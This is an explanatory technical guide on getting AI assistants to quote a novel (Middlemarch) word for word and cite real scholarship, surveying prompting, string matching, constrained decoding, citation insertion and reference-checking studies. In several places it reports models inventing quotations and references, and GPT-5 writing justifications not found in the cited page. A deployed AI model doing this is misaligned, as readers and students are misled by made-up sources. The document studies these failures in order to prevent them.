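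Developers can use four methods to make an assistant quote a book word for word. All four require a copy of the book, but they differ in their guarantees and drawbacks.

| Method | Guarantee | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for quotations first and the answer second | None | The model alters or invents wording | Extra output |
| Search the text for each quotation | Any quotation that passes is in the text | A loose search passes altered wording | A little code, and a plan for quotations that fail |
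| Restrict the model to the text while it quotes | Anything written in restricted mode is a continuous piece of the text | The model quotes outside that mode, or picks the wrong words | Control over how the model chooses tokens, and slower answers |
| Have the model give a location and let software insert the words | The inserted words come from the text | The location is wrong, or the model also quotes in its own prose | Dividing and numbering the text |

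None of these methods can tell whether the assistant has named the right speaker or whether the words mean what it claims.

### Asking for quotations first

*Claude is hallucinating*, an early Anthropic help page for developers, suggested asking Claude to copy out the relevant passages word for word and then answer from them. The suggested prompt also let the model reply that it couldn't find any relevant quotes. Anthropic had noticed that models seemed less likely to invent quotations from a long document than to answer a direct question about it incorrectly, but invented quotations were more likely with documents of under 300 words.

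Anthropic's current guidance, *Reduce hallucinations*, still recommends the method for documents of more than 20,000 tokens. Developers can also reverse the order by having the model draft an answer, look for a quotation to support each claim, and delete any claim for which it finds none.

Instructions need to allow the model to return no quotation, because readers sometimes ask for a character's words on a subject the character never mentions. A model required to quote something would then have to invent it. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a question-answering system for research papers, has the model list exact passages from each document and return an empty list if it finds nothing relevant.

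Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how accurately 14 models quote a source. They gave each model 222 medical questions and sections of four clinical guidelines, and told it to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program then looked for each quotation in the section the model had cited, allowing small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle. It found more than 94 per cent of the quotations from each of eleven models, including every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It found 66 to 79 per cent of those from the other three, all small models.

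A model that copies well from one kind of text may copy badly from another. GPT-5.4 scored 97 per cent on quotations from the guidelines. But when *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models on ten interviews, only 47 per cent of GPT-5.4's quotations from parents matched the transcripts, or 59 per cent ignoring punctuation. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95 per cent on the same interviews.

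Quotations that don't match the original word for word are often close to it. In *VetScore* (2026), a test on veterinary questions, only 42 per cent of the excerpts Mistral Small 4 cited matched their source exactly. However, most of the mismatches across all the models were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases.

### Searching the text for each quotation

A program can store the whole novel as a *string*, or sequence of characters, and check whether the quotation occurs in it. This works even when the model has answered from memory, because only the program needs the text.

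Some developers use an approximate comparison instead, so that a stray comma doesn't sink a good quotation. The programming language Python includes a tool, difflib, that computes

similarity = 2M ÷ T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both strings. Identical strings score 1. The formula suits two strings of similar length, but not a quotation and the much longer passage it comes from. A perfect 60-character quotation compared with a 600-character passage scores 2 × 60 ÷ 660, or about 0.18, because the other 540 characters of the passage have nothing to match.

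In *Models for minimalist RAG*, Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) scored quotations by comparing them with whole passages. They counted a quotation as exact if it scored 0.8 or above and as inaccurate if it scored below 0.5. But a perfect quotation can reach 0.8 only if it makes up at least two thirds of the passage, and one that makes up less than a third always scores below 0.5. They reported that 36 to 49 per cent of the quotations from three small models were accurate, but those figures may depend as much on the length of the quotations as on their accuracy.

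Anthropic's early help page has a better formula, which divides the longest unbroken match by the length of the quotation. A perfect quotation scores 1 whatever its length. The page's second formula counts the single-character edits needed to turn the quotation into the document, then subtracts the difference in length. It is useless on a whole novel. *Middlemarch* has nearly two million characters, and the letters of almost any English sentence occur in it in the right order, scattered over a few pages. An invented quotation would therefore need no edits beyond the difference in length and would get a perfect score.

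A wrong quotation can pass even the better formula. Mr Farebrother warns Dorothea in the same chapter that "character is not cut in marble—it is not something solid and unalterable". The table compares three altered quotations with the original wording and also includes the perfect 60-character quotation.

| Quotation | Similarity (2M ÷ T) | Longest match ÷ length of quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, 60 characters from a 600-character passage | 0.18 | 1.00 |
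| Dorothea's sentence with "for each other" | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| "character is cut in marble" | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| "it is something solid and unalterable" | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The last two quotations both drop "not", which reverses Farebrother's meaning. The first has a low longest-match score only because the missing word comes in the middle and splits the match in half. In the second, "not" comes near the start, so most of the quotation still matches in one piece. With a threshold of 0.8, both formulas would approve this quotation and the misquotation of Dorothea.

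Some systems use even looser checks. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which assesses whether the ideas in a research paper are new, accepts a quotation if its matching algorithm gives a confidence score above 0.6. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's fiction, checks Bible quotations by searching for four-word fragments. With that method, a quotation beginning "what do we live" would match Dorothea's sentence whatever words came next.

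Approximate matching is good for finding the passage that a reader or a model is quoting, but the program should keep the quotation marks only if the match is exact. If the nearest passage differs slightly, the program can substitute the novel's wording and tell the reader that Eliot wrote "to each other". If no passage is close, it should delete the quotation or have the model paraphrase.

By default, difflib ignores very common characters when the second string has 200 characters or more, which can make comparisons of long quotations unreliable. Developers who use it on prose should switch this setting off.

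### Punctuation, ellipses and editions

Even an exact search has to ignore some differences. Project Gutenberg's plain-text files break lines after about 70 characters, so Dorothea's 76-character sentence runs over a line break and a simple search for it fails. The program should first make line breaks, dashes and quotation marks uniform in both the quotation and a working copy of the novel. It can then search that copy and display the words from the original file. It should not remove all punctuation, because that would make Dorothea's question indistinguishable from a statement.

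If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program can search for each piece separately and require the pieces to appear in the right order within one paragraph. But "character is … cut in marble" would pass that test even though it leaves out the word "not". A developer can have the program reject any omission that contains a negative word, or show the omitted words to a reviewer.

Writers also add words in square brackets, usually to explain who "he" or "she" is. In its early guidance, Anthropic accepts these additions if they are accurate, but a string search cannot check that the name is right. It is simpler to forbid them and explain the pronoun outside the quotation. Anthropic also suggests forbidding them if developers find inaccurate additions.

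Novelists often interrupt a speech to describe the speaker. In *Middlemarch*, Farebrother begins "But, my dear Mrs. Casaubon", and Eliot mentions his gentle smile before he goes on to "character is not cut in marble". A quotation that joins the two halves is faithful to what he says, but it doesn't appear in the novel as a continuous string. The assistant can avoid this by quoting only one half.

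Editions differ in spelling as well as content. Project Gutenberg's text has "ardor" where British editions have "ardour", so a search of one can miss a correct quotation from the other. The assistant should consider whether the reader has another edition before telling them that a quotation is false.

To quote a translation word for word, the assistant needs the text of that translation. If someone asks in French for Dorothea's sentence, no French wording will match Eliot's English. If the program has a published French translation on file, the assistant can quote it and name the translator. Otherwise it should quote the English and offer its own French version, labelled as its own translation.

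### Restricting the model while it quotes

*Constrained decoding* limits which tokens the model can choose, so it prevents errors that a search would find only after the model had made them. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a version called Constrained Hybrid Decoding. They designed it for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where answers must reproduce the approved manual exactly.

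The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. The software then switches to a restricted mode and works out which tokens could come next in the supplied text. In this mode,

- a token that continues an unbroken stretch of the text keeps its normal score;
- the closing bracket also keeps its normal score;
- every other token gets a score of minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

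The model chooses one of the remaining tokens, and the software repeats the process for the next token. When the model chooses the closing bracket, it goes back to writing freely. The answer cannot end in the middle of a quotation, and if the quotation reaches the end of the source, the software closes the bracket itself.

Suppose a model using this method has quoted Dorothea's sentence as far as "less difficult" and is about to write "for", as in the popular misquotation. The next word in the novel is "to", so the model can only write "to" or stop quoting, however high a probability it assigns to "for".

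Signé and colleagues tested three small open-weight models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. When the models had to put quotations in brackets but could write them freely, an average of 64 to 87 per cent of the quotations were in the supplied text, depending on the model. The lowest result was 37 per cent, for Mistral Nemo on one set of medical questions. When the researchers restricted what the models could write as quotations, the averages rose to between 98.5 and almost 100 per cent.

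The few remaining failures seem to have come from the switch. A model sometimes produced a token that combined the opening bracket with the first letter of the quotation, so the software didn't recognise the bracket. Signé and colleagues suggest giving the model special tokens to start and end a quotation. Such tokens would also suit novels better than ordinary quotation marks, which can occur inside a quoted passage.

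The restriction ensures that the quoted words are genuine, but the model can still choose the wrong ones. The share of quoted spans that exactly matched the expected answer rose from 24 to 28 per cent for Mistral Nemo and hardly changed for the other two models. These figures are low partly because the expected answers to one set of questions were whole sentences, while the models tended to quote key words. If a model starts to invent a line for Dorothea, the software may steer it into a real but irrelevant sentence that begins the same way.

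The method also slows answers down. On texts averaging 831 tokens, restricted answers took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds and unrestricted ones took 1.6 to 2.5 seconds. *Middlemarch* is about 500 times as long, which could increase the delay, but a developer could build the index of possible continuations once and reuse it for every question. The method requires control over the model's choice of each token. Developers have that control when they run an open-weight model on their own computers, but usually not when they use a model through a commercial provider.

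Other methods merely encourage a model to follow the text. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, run the model twice for each token, once with the question and the documents and once with the documents alone. They then combine the two probabilities:

combined probability ∝ (with the question)^(1/(1+ρ)) × (documents alone)^(ρ/(1+ρ))

The weight ρ sets how strongly the documents count. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

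Suppose that the only two candidates after "less difficult" are "for" and "to", and that ρ is 1. The model gives "for" a probability of 60 per cent when given the question and 10 per cent when given only the documents. For each word, the formula multiplies the square roots of the two probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. This gives "for" about 29 per cent, so the misquotation is less likely but still possible. Shihab and colleagues report that their method improves factual accuracy and citations, so it may help with the assistant's own sentences, but it can't guarantee that a quotation matches the original word for word.

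### Letting software insert the words

To keep the model from misspelling a quotation, software copies the words from the stored text. The model gives only their location, as with the paragraph labels for plot details.

Anthropic offers developers a feature that does this, described in its *Citations*. The developer sends a document with the question and switches citations on. The service divides plain text and PDF files into sentences, and the model adds references to its claims, each pointing to one or more consecutive sentences. Software turns each reference into the exact words and their location, given as a character range for plain text and a page range for a PDF. The developer pays for a little extra input but not for the quoted words as output.

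Anthropic guaranteed in an earlier version of its page *Citations* that every citation would point to a valid place in the supplied documents. When it launched the citation feature, Anthropic (2025) reported from its own tests that the feature increased recall, the share of relevant passages that an answer cites, by up to 15 per cent over most developers' own systems.

But the model still writes the rest of the answer freely. It could write that Dorothea thinks we live to make life "less difficult for each other" and attach a citation to the correct sentence. The reader would see a misquotation in the answer and the true wording in the note. To prevent this, the developer can tell the model not to use quotation marks and can display the inserted words as the quotation. The developer can also run a string search on anything the model puts in quotation marks anyway.

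The program also has to check that a citation is present, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee one for each piece of information when a developer asks for several. A prompt for only structured data may produce few citations or none.

Developers can build a similar system with any model by using their own paragraph labels or line numbers. *SafeLLM* (2026) includes one prompt that has the model copy sentences verbatim and another that has it end its reply with line numbers alone, such as 12–18. If the model gives a wrong number, the reader sees a real but irrelevant passage, which is easier to notice than a changed preposition in a quotation. The line-number prompt also includes an instruction to list any line that might be relevant, which suits a safety manual better than a request for one sentence of Eliot's.

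A reader may want only a phrase from a long sentence, such as the opening sentence of *Middlemarch*. The model can give the sentence's number and the first and last words of the phrase, and the program can extract the phrase. The program can also enforce a maximum length for quotations, which matters for books still in copyright.

For most book assistants, insertion by location is the best choice, with a string search to check anything the model quotes in its own prose. Asking for quotations first works well with either method, because it makes the model look for evidence before it answers. Constrained decoding best suits a developer who already runs an open-weight model and wants quotations to appear within the model's own sentences.

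### Real words, wrong speaker

If an assistant credits Farebrother's remark about marble to Dorothea, a string search won't notice, but other programs can identify speakers fairly well. Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, trained one on a collection of more than 35,000 speeches from 22 English novels, always testing it on novels it had not trained on. It named the right speaker 94.5 per cent of the time, about five percentage points better than an earlier method based on a language model. The accuracy depended on how much help the narrator gives:

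| How the novel indicates the speaker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| By name, as in "said Dorothea" | 99.3% |
| By a pronoun or description, as in "she said" | 95.5% |
| Not at all | 89.3% |

At that overall accuracy, the program still names the wrong speaker nearly 90 times in an average novel from the collection. The researchers also gave it a list of characters and left out those with fewer than ten mentions, so an assistant that has to compile its own list would probably do worse. The main step takes less than half a second per novel on a specialised processor, after other software has found the names and worked out who each pronoun refers to. A developer can therefore label every speech in *Middlemarch* once, in advance, and have a person check the speeches whose speaker the narrator doesn't indicate.

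Such a program covers only speeches, but a narrator's words can also mislead. In chapter 1, Eliot's narrator remarks that "Sane people did what their neighbors did". The line parodies what respectable society thinks of a young woman with ideas. An assistant that offered it as Eliot's advice would quote her accurately but misrepresent her meaning.

### Real words, wrong meaning

Farebrother says "character is not cut in marble" as a warning. Dorothea has argued that Lydgate's good character should count in his favour, and Farebrother answers that a character "may become diseased as our bodies do". Dorothea then replies, more hopefully, that it may also be "rescued and healed". A motivational website could quote Farebrother's line word for word and still misrepresent him, because on its own the line sounds like encouragement and suggests that people can improve.

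The remedy for quotations that mislead out of context is to give the model, and often the reader, more of the surrounding text. *ACL-Verbatim* includes a prompt for selecting the sentences that introduce and conclude a point as well as the one that states it. For a novel, the program can fetch the paragraphs before and after a quotation and have a second model judge whether they change its meaning.

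A quotation can also be accurate and in context but too short to prove the claim it accompanies. In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, 98 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims came with a word-for-word quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37 per cent of them. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached 78 per cent. Most of the shortfall came from details missing from the quotation. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation included only the dose and the purpose.

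The missing evidence was usually nearby in the text. When another model searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85 per cent. Requiring support for every point in the prompt also helped most models, but some claims still lacked full support.

The same thing can easily happen with a novel. Suppose an assistant claims that Dorothea defends Lydgate because he looked after her when she was ill, and quotes her question about making life less difficult. That question expresses only her general principle. She gives the reason in her next sentence, where she recalls that he attended her in her illness, so the assistant should quote both sentences.

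A quotation supports an argument if the argument works with the quotation in place. Thai and Iyyer included this condition in their instructions when they asked models to find the passages missing from literary criticism. People often fail to meet this condition. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, cite two studies of leading academic journals, which found that about 19 and 25 per cent of citations misrepresented their sources.

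Language models can help with this judgement, but they are unreliable at the simpler task of checking whether the words appear in the cited place. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs, corrupted some of them, and tested whether 14 model configurations could tell if the cited text supported the claim. When the cited case was replaced with an unrelated one, the models detected 93 to 100 per cent of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they detected 37 to 61 per cent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs.

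Many of these citations included a quotation. Among those with a wrong page number that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited page in 92 per cent of cases. In one, a court had quoted the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the page supplied to GPT-5 was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 justified accepting the citation with a sentence that wasn't on the page either. Verma found such invented justifications in about two thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed.

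Telling the models to check for the quoted words helped them catch wrong citations, but it also made them flag more correct ones. On court opinions, the share of wrong page numbers that GPT-5 caught rose from 56 to 69 per cent, while its false alarms on correct citations rose from 12 to 17 per cent.

A string search would have flagged the casino page. It can also flag accurate quotations that contain brackets or ellipses, but a developer can write rules for those. The program should therefore run the search first and give the model the result, so that the model only has to check whether the quoted words support the claim.

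## Producing references to works that exist and say what is claimed

In chapter 15 of *Middlemarch*, Eliot's narrator promises to concentrate on "this particular web" of human lives rather than the whole universe. Critics have written about the novel's webs and threads for decades, so a student might reasonably ask an assistant for a study of the web image. The assistant has to recall a title or search for one.

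### False references in published papers

Most measurements of false references come from the sciences, where large indexes list most papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections. They estimate that papers from 2025 alone contain at least 146,932 references to works that don't exist.

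To reach that figure, Zhao and colleagues had a program look up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of research. It matched 95.1 per cent. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works, and the program tried again with cleaner titles, which left 1.54 per cent unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar matched some of those. The remainder included garbled titles and obscure but genuine works. Reference lists contained both long before ChatGPT, so the researchers used the unmatched rate from before its release as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. In August 2025 the excess was about 12,700 references a month, and they assumed that the trend continued to the end of the year.

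This method estimates how many references are false but does not show which ones. The estimate is probably too low, because the program accepts any real title even if the author or date is wrong. In August 2025, an estimated 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of all references were false in three of the collections, and 1.9 per cent in SSRN, which holds papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. Reviewers easily miss false references because there are often only one or two in a long list of real ones. Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that about 85 per cent of the false references remained.

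Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences held in 2024 and 2025, and found at least one false reference in 295 of them. Only 20 of the 295 were from 2024. They checked only references that mentioned these conferences or the preprint site arXiv, and stopped checking a paper once they had found one false reference, so they did not count the total number of false references.

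The timing suggests that AI is responsible for much of the increase in references to non-existent works. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 papers of four computing conferences. They found no references with non-existent titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, some of which were rewordings of real titles. None of the papers acknowledged using AI to produce references, although all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use.

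### What models produce before anyone checks

Rates of false references are much higher in tests of the models themselves than in published papers, because authors remove some before they publish. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself invented.

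A response counted as fabricated if its title matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. The share of fabricated responses ranged from 10.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 per cent for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The figure for Opus 4.8 was low partly because it declined to answer 52.1 per cent of the time. Of the references it supplied, 21.3 per cent were false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined, and about 13 per cent of its references were false.

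Those percentages leave out real papers with wrong details, which Topaz and colleagues measured separately. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave a real paper with a working identifier about 77 per cent of the time. But Opus 4.6 got the author list right for 79 per cent of those papers, and Sonnet 4.5 for only 29 per cent. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the right first author and invented the others. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6 per cent of its responses.

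*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten mostly smaller models, also without web search, and collected 69,557 references on engineering, climate, biomedical and AI topics. The rate of false references ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under a looser standard for matching references to catalogue records, Haiku's rate fell to 22.8 per cent, and the range across all ten models was 9.3 to 23.8 per cent. The looser standard is probably more accurate, because 71 of the 75 references checked that passed only that standard were real.

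Naser also had the models explain the same topics without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a reference. He concludes that requests for references cause the fabrication. However, the instructions for this part of the test told the models not to cite any papers or authors. The result shows that models follow such an instruction, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show what they would do without it.

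Web search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten AI systems cited in research reports. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. The worst result came from a "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* also found false references from every chat tool it tested except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical service.

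### Why the rates differ, and what they mean for literary criticism

The studies count different things. Zhao and colleagues estimated the share of published references that are false, Sakai and colleagues the share of papers with at least one false reference, and Topaz and colleagues the share of a model's responses. Comparing 0.3 per cent with 98.4 per cent would mostly mean comparing a finished paper by a human author with the unchecked output of a tiny model.

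Some of the variation is real, though. In the biomedical test, when a developer supplied models of several sizes, its smallest gave the fewest real papers. False references are also more common for recent works than for old ones. *GhostCite* (2026) found false-reference rates of 14 to 95 per cent across 13 models, and reports that the rate rose from 28 per cent for works dated 2000 to 99 per cent for works dated 2025. In Naser's test, 74 per cent of references were false when the models had to list recent advances and 55 per cent when they had to list influential papers. Both figures are higher than his overall average of 42 per cent, apparently because that average includes answers in which the models chose papers from a supplied list.

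None of these studies tested literary criticism, and the nearest evidence comes from a small, old study. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 wrote introductions with references on five science topics and five from philosophy and psychology, which the study counted as humanities. About three quarters of the references in each group existed. GPT-3.5 gave the right DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for an article or book, for 33 per cent of the science references and 8.5 per cent of the humanities ones. Humanities publishers have been slower to adopt DOIs, and many books have none.

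A developer therefore has to measure an assistant's error rate for studies of *Middlemarch* directly rather than quote any of these percentages. A model may well be more accurate about a much-cited essay on Eliot than about an average biomedical paper, and less accurate about a chapter in a forgotten collection. Checking is also harder, because many of the best books on the novel have no DOI for a program to look up.

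### Looking up a reference

Before assistants could search, researchers tried to detect false references by questioning the model. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal and colleagues repeatedly asked a model who wrote a work it had named. The model tended to give the same authors each time for a real work and different ones for an invented work. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) reports that these checks reduced the rate of false discoveries by 20 to 30 per cent.

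A reference is more likely to be invented if the model doesn't give it again when asked the same question. In Naser's test, 89 per cent of references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts were real, compared with 29 per cent of those it gave only once. Asking a model whether a reference is real works badly. The models in *GhostCite* were right 38 per cent of the time on average, while random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

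A catalogue is much better evidence, and the assistant should search one before it names any work. For the student's request, a program can search by subject in WorldCat, a shared catalogue of libraries around the world, and the MLA International Bibliography, an index of literary criticism that includes essays. The model then chooses from the records the search returns. If it remembers a title, it can search for it, but the student shouldn't see the title until the program has found a record for it.

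Next, the program looks up the identifier, if there is one, and checks that it belongs to the same work. A working identifier can belong to a different work. One model in the biomedical test paired the exact title of a real study of fat tissue around the heart with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Books usually have an ISBN instead of a DOI. The last digit of a modern ISBN is calculated from the other twelve, so a program can reject many invented numbers without looking them up. But one random number in ten will pass, and only a catalogue can show which book a number belongs to.

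The program then compares the title, author, year and publisher with the record. It can accept a missing subtitle, but it should compare authors' full names. Patricia Beer and Gillian Beer both wrote about George Eliot, and a program that compared only surnames would accept a reference that credited one with the other's book. A different year or publisher needs further checking, because it may belong to another edition.

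A reference can be incomplete without being false. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained demonstrably invented details and repeated searches had failed to find the work. A reference that only lacked its authors or journal didn't count. An assistant checking a student's bibliography should apply the same standard and ask for missing details before calling a reference false.

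### A study of the web in *Middlemarch*

Suppose the assistant answers the student from memory with this false reference: Gillian Beer, *The Web of Sympathy: Metaphor in Middlemarch* (Cambridge University Press, 1981). It is plausible because Beer is a well-known critic of Eliot and Cambridge has published her work. Invented references often use famous names. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference named a real author, that person had on average published 69 per cent more than authors named in comparable real references. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar error when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people.

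A search for Beer's name succeeds, so a careless check would stop there. A search for the exact title finds no such book. The closest record is for a different work:

| Field | Assistant's reference | Closest record |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Gillian Beer | Gillian Beer |
| Title | *The Web of Sympathy: Metaphor in Middlemarch* | *Darwin's Plots: Evolutionary Narrative in Darwin, George Eliot and Nineteenth-Century Fiction* |
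| Publisher | Cambridge University Press | Routledge & Kegan Paul |
| Year | 1981 | 1983 |

The publisher alone would prove little, since Cambridge later reissued *Darwin's Plots*. But the titles have almost nothing in common, so the program should discard the first reference and treat *Darwin's Plots* as a new candidate. It shouldn't keep the old title with the new date, or apply the model's claims about the false book to the real one. *Darwin's Plots* does discuss the web in *Middlemarch*, so the assistant can recommend it after confirming this in the text.

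Sometimes a search finds nothing suitable. The assistant could then reply:

> I searched WorldCat and the MLA International Bibliography for studies of the web image in *Middlemarch* and didn't find one I could confirm. There may still be one, perhaps as a chapter in a book on a wider subject. You could ask a librarian to search for "Eliot" with "metaphor" or "imagery". I can also list the passages in the novel where the image appears.

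This tells the student where the assistant looked, so a librarian doesn't have to repeat the search. It also avoids claiming that no study exists. The program should fill in the catalogue names from its record of the searches it ran, because a model can invent a search as easily as a book. The reply must not suggest that the remembered title "may be worth looking for", since that would send the student looking for a book that doesn't exist.

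### Copying the record without the model

Even after a model has found the right work, it can introduce errors as it writes out the reference. To prevent this, Szeider's system connects a model to DBLP, a catalogue of computer science publications, and has software write the reference. The model interprets a vague request, searches the catalogue, picks a record and passes on only its key. The software then fetches the record from DBLP and writes it directly to a file, so the model never retypes a name or a date. Having software insert a quotation by its location follows the same principle.

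Szeider tested the system with 104 deliberately vague descriptions of papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to find each paper in three ways. The table gives the averages of three runs.

| Result | Web search only | Catalogue search, model writes the reference | Catalogue search, software copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
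| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Details altered | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Searching the catalogue fixed most failures to find a paper, and copying the record fixed the missing details. With web search alone, the model had also "corrected" unfamiliar names, turning Ma'mon Abu Hammad into Manal Abu Hammad. Neither change did much to stop the model from choosing the wrong paper, because several works could fit a vague description. A perfect copy of the wrong record looks trustworthy, so an assistant that finds several candidates should ask the reader which one they mean. The test favoured the catalogue, because every paper came from DBLP and the answers were checked against DBLP's records.

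In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to write a BibTeX entry for each of 931 scientific papers. BibTeX is a file format that stores each part of a reference in its own field. The models had each paper's title and authors and could search the web. They got 83.6 per cent of the fields right, but only 50.9 per cent of the entries had no errors. They got 92.7 per cent of fields right for famous papers and 65 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026, although they almost always searched for the recent ones.

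A program then fetched a record for each paper from a service that collects data from publishers and indexes, and each model revised its entry to match. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8 per cent of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, fetch the record and write the entry in one step, that figure was 4.8 per cent. It is safer to correct entries in a separate step after the search.

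The gain would probably be smaller for the student's request. The program apparently began its lookup with the web address or DOI in the test data, so the model didn't have to find the right paper first. The test covered only scientific papers, most with DOIs, and no books. The scoring was also lenient, counting the author field as correct if the first author's surname matched.

For a book assistant, the stricter design is better and no harder to build. To cite *Darwin's Plots*, the model gives the book's catalogue number, and software fetches the record and prints it in the required style. The model still writes the sentences around the reference and could call the author Patricia Beer instead of Gillian Beer, so the software should check names and titles in those sentences against the record.

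### Checking that the work supports the claim

A reference can have every bibliographic detail right and still fail to support the sentence it accompanies. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, in which the references fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences. Those products are now old, but Claude Opus 5's quotations had a similar weakness in Zhang and colleagues' medical test.

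One cause is that the model sometimes writes a claim before it looks for a source. Rao and colleagues report that Wallat and colleagues found up to 57 per cent of the citations in some answers were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model had written the claim from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. The document may happen to support the claim, but it is safer to find the evidence before writing the answer, as with quotations.

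To check whether a work supports a claim, a person or a second model needs the relevant pages and the claim broken into single statements. Suppose the assistant tells the student that, according to Gillian Beer, Eliot took the image of the web from Darwin. This says both that Beer connects Eliot's web with Darwin's and that she believes Eliot borrowed it. *Darwin's Plots* supports the first statement by setting Eliot's image beside Darwin's phrase "inextricable web of affinities". The second statement is stronger, and the assistant should drop it unless it can find a page where Beer says so.

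The checker must also establish whose opinion a passage expresses. Critics often summarise another critic's argument at length before they disagree with it, so a paragraph can contain the statement being checked even though its author holds the opposite view. Reading to the end of the section usually settles this. If the assistant quotes the critic, the quotation needs the same word-for-word check as one from the novel.

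Programs can help check whether a source supports a claim. Rao and colleagues mention one, SemanticCite, that did this with 84 per cent accuracy when it could read the source. At that rate, about one in six results would be wrong, so it makes sense to use such a program to find the doubtful cases and have a person read those.

Often the assistant can't open the work, because most modern criticism is in copyright and many older books exist only on paper. A catalogue record is then enough to recommend the book but not to describe its argument. The assistant can tell the student that *Darwin's Plots* is a study of evolutionary ideas in Eliot and other novelists, which the full title shows, and that it hasn't been able to read what Beer says about the web. If it has an abstract or a review, it can say a little more, as long as it names that source.

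### When the check itself fails

Catalogues have gaps, so a failed search doesn't prove that a reference is false. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, but only one in ten contained a false reference. Most of the other flags came from errors in reading the PDF files or matching the titles. Papers with more flags were more likely to contain a false reference, with the share rising from about 5 per cent of those with a single flag to 77 per cent of those with four or more. Bienz and colleagues' checker, which accepts only perfect matches, leaves about five to ten references per paper for a person to look up.

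Literary criticism will produce more of these false alarms. J. Hillis Miller's essay "Optic and Semiotic in *Middlemarch*" appeared in the collection *The Worlds of Victorian Fiction*, edited by Jerome H. Buckley (Harvard University Press, 1975). Library catalogues often list a collection without listing its essays, so a search for Miller's title may find nothing. The program should also search for the collection and check its table of contents. Until it has done so, it should report the essay as "not found" rather than "false".

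Websites can also block a checking program. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1 per cent. But the tool couldn't classify 10 to 20 per cent of the addresses, often because a publisher's site blocks automated visitors. The researchers opened 600 of these addresses in an ordinary browser program, and 89 per cent led to working sites, though many pages were behind a paywall or some other barrier. The model also has to act on the result. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

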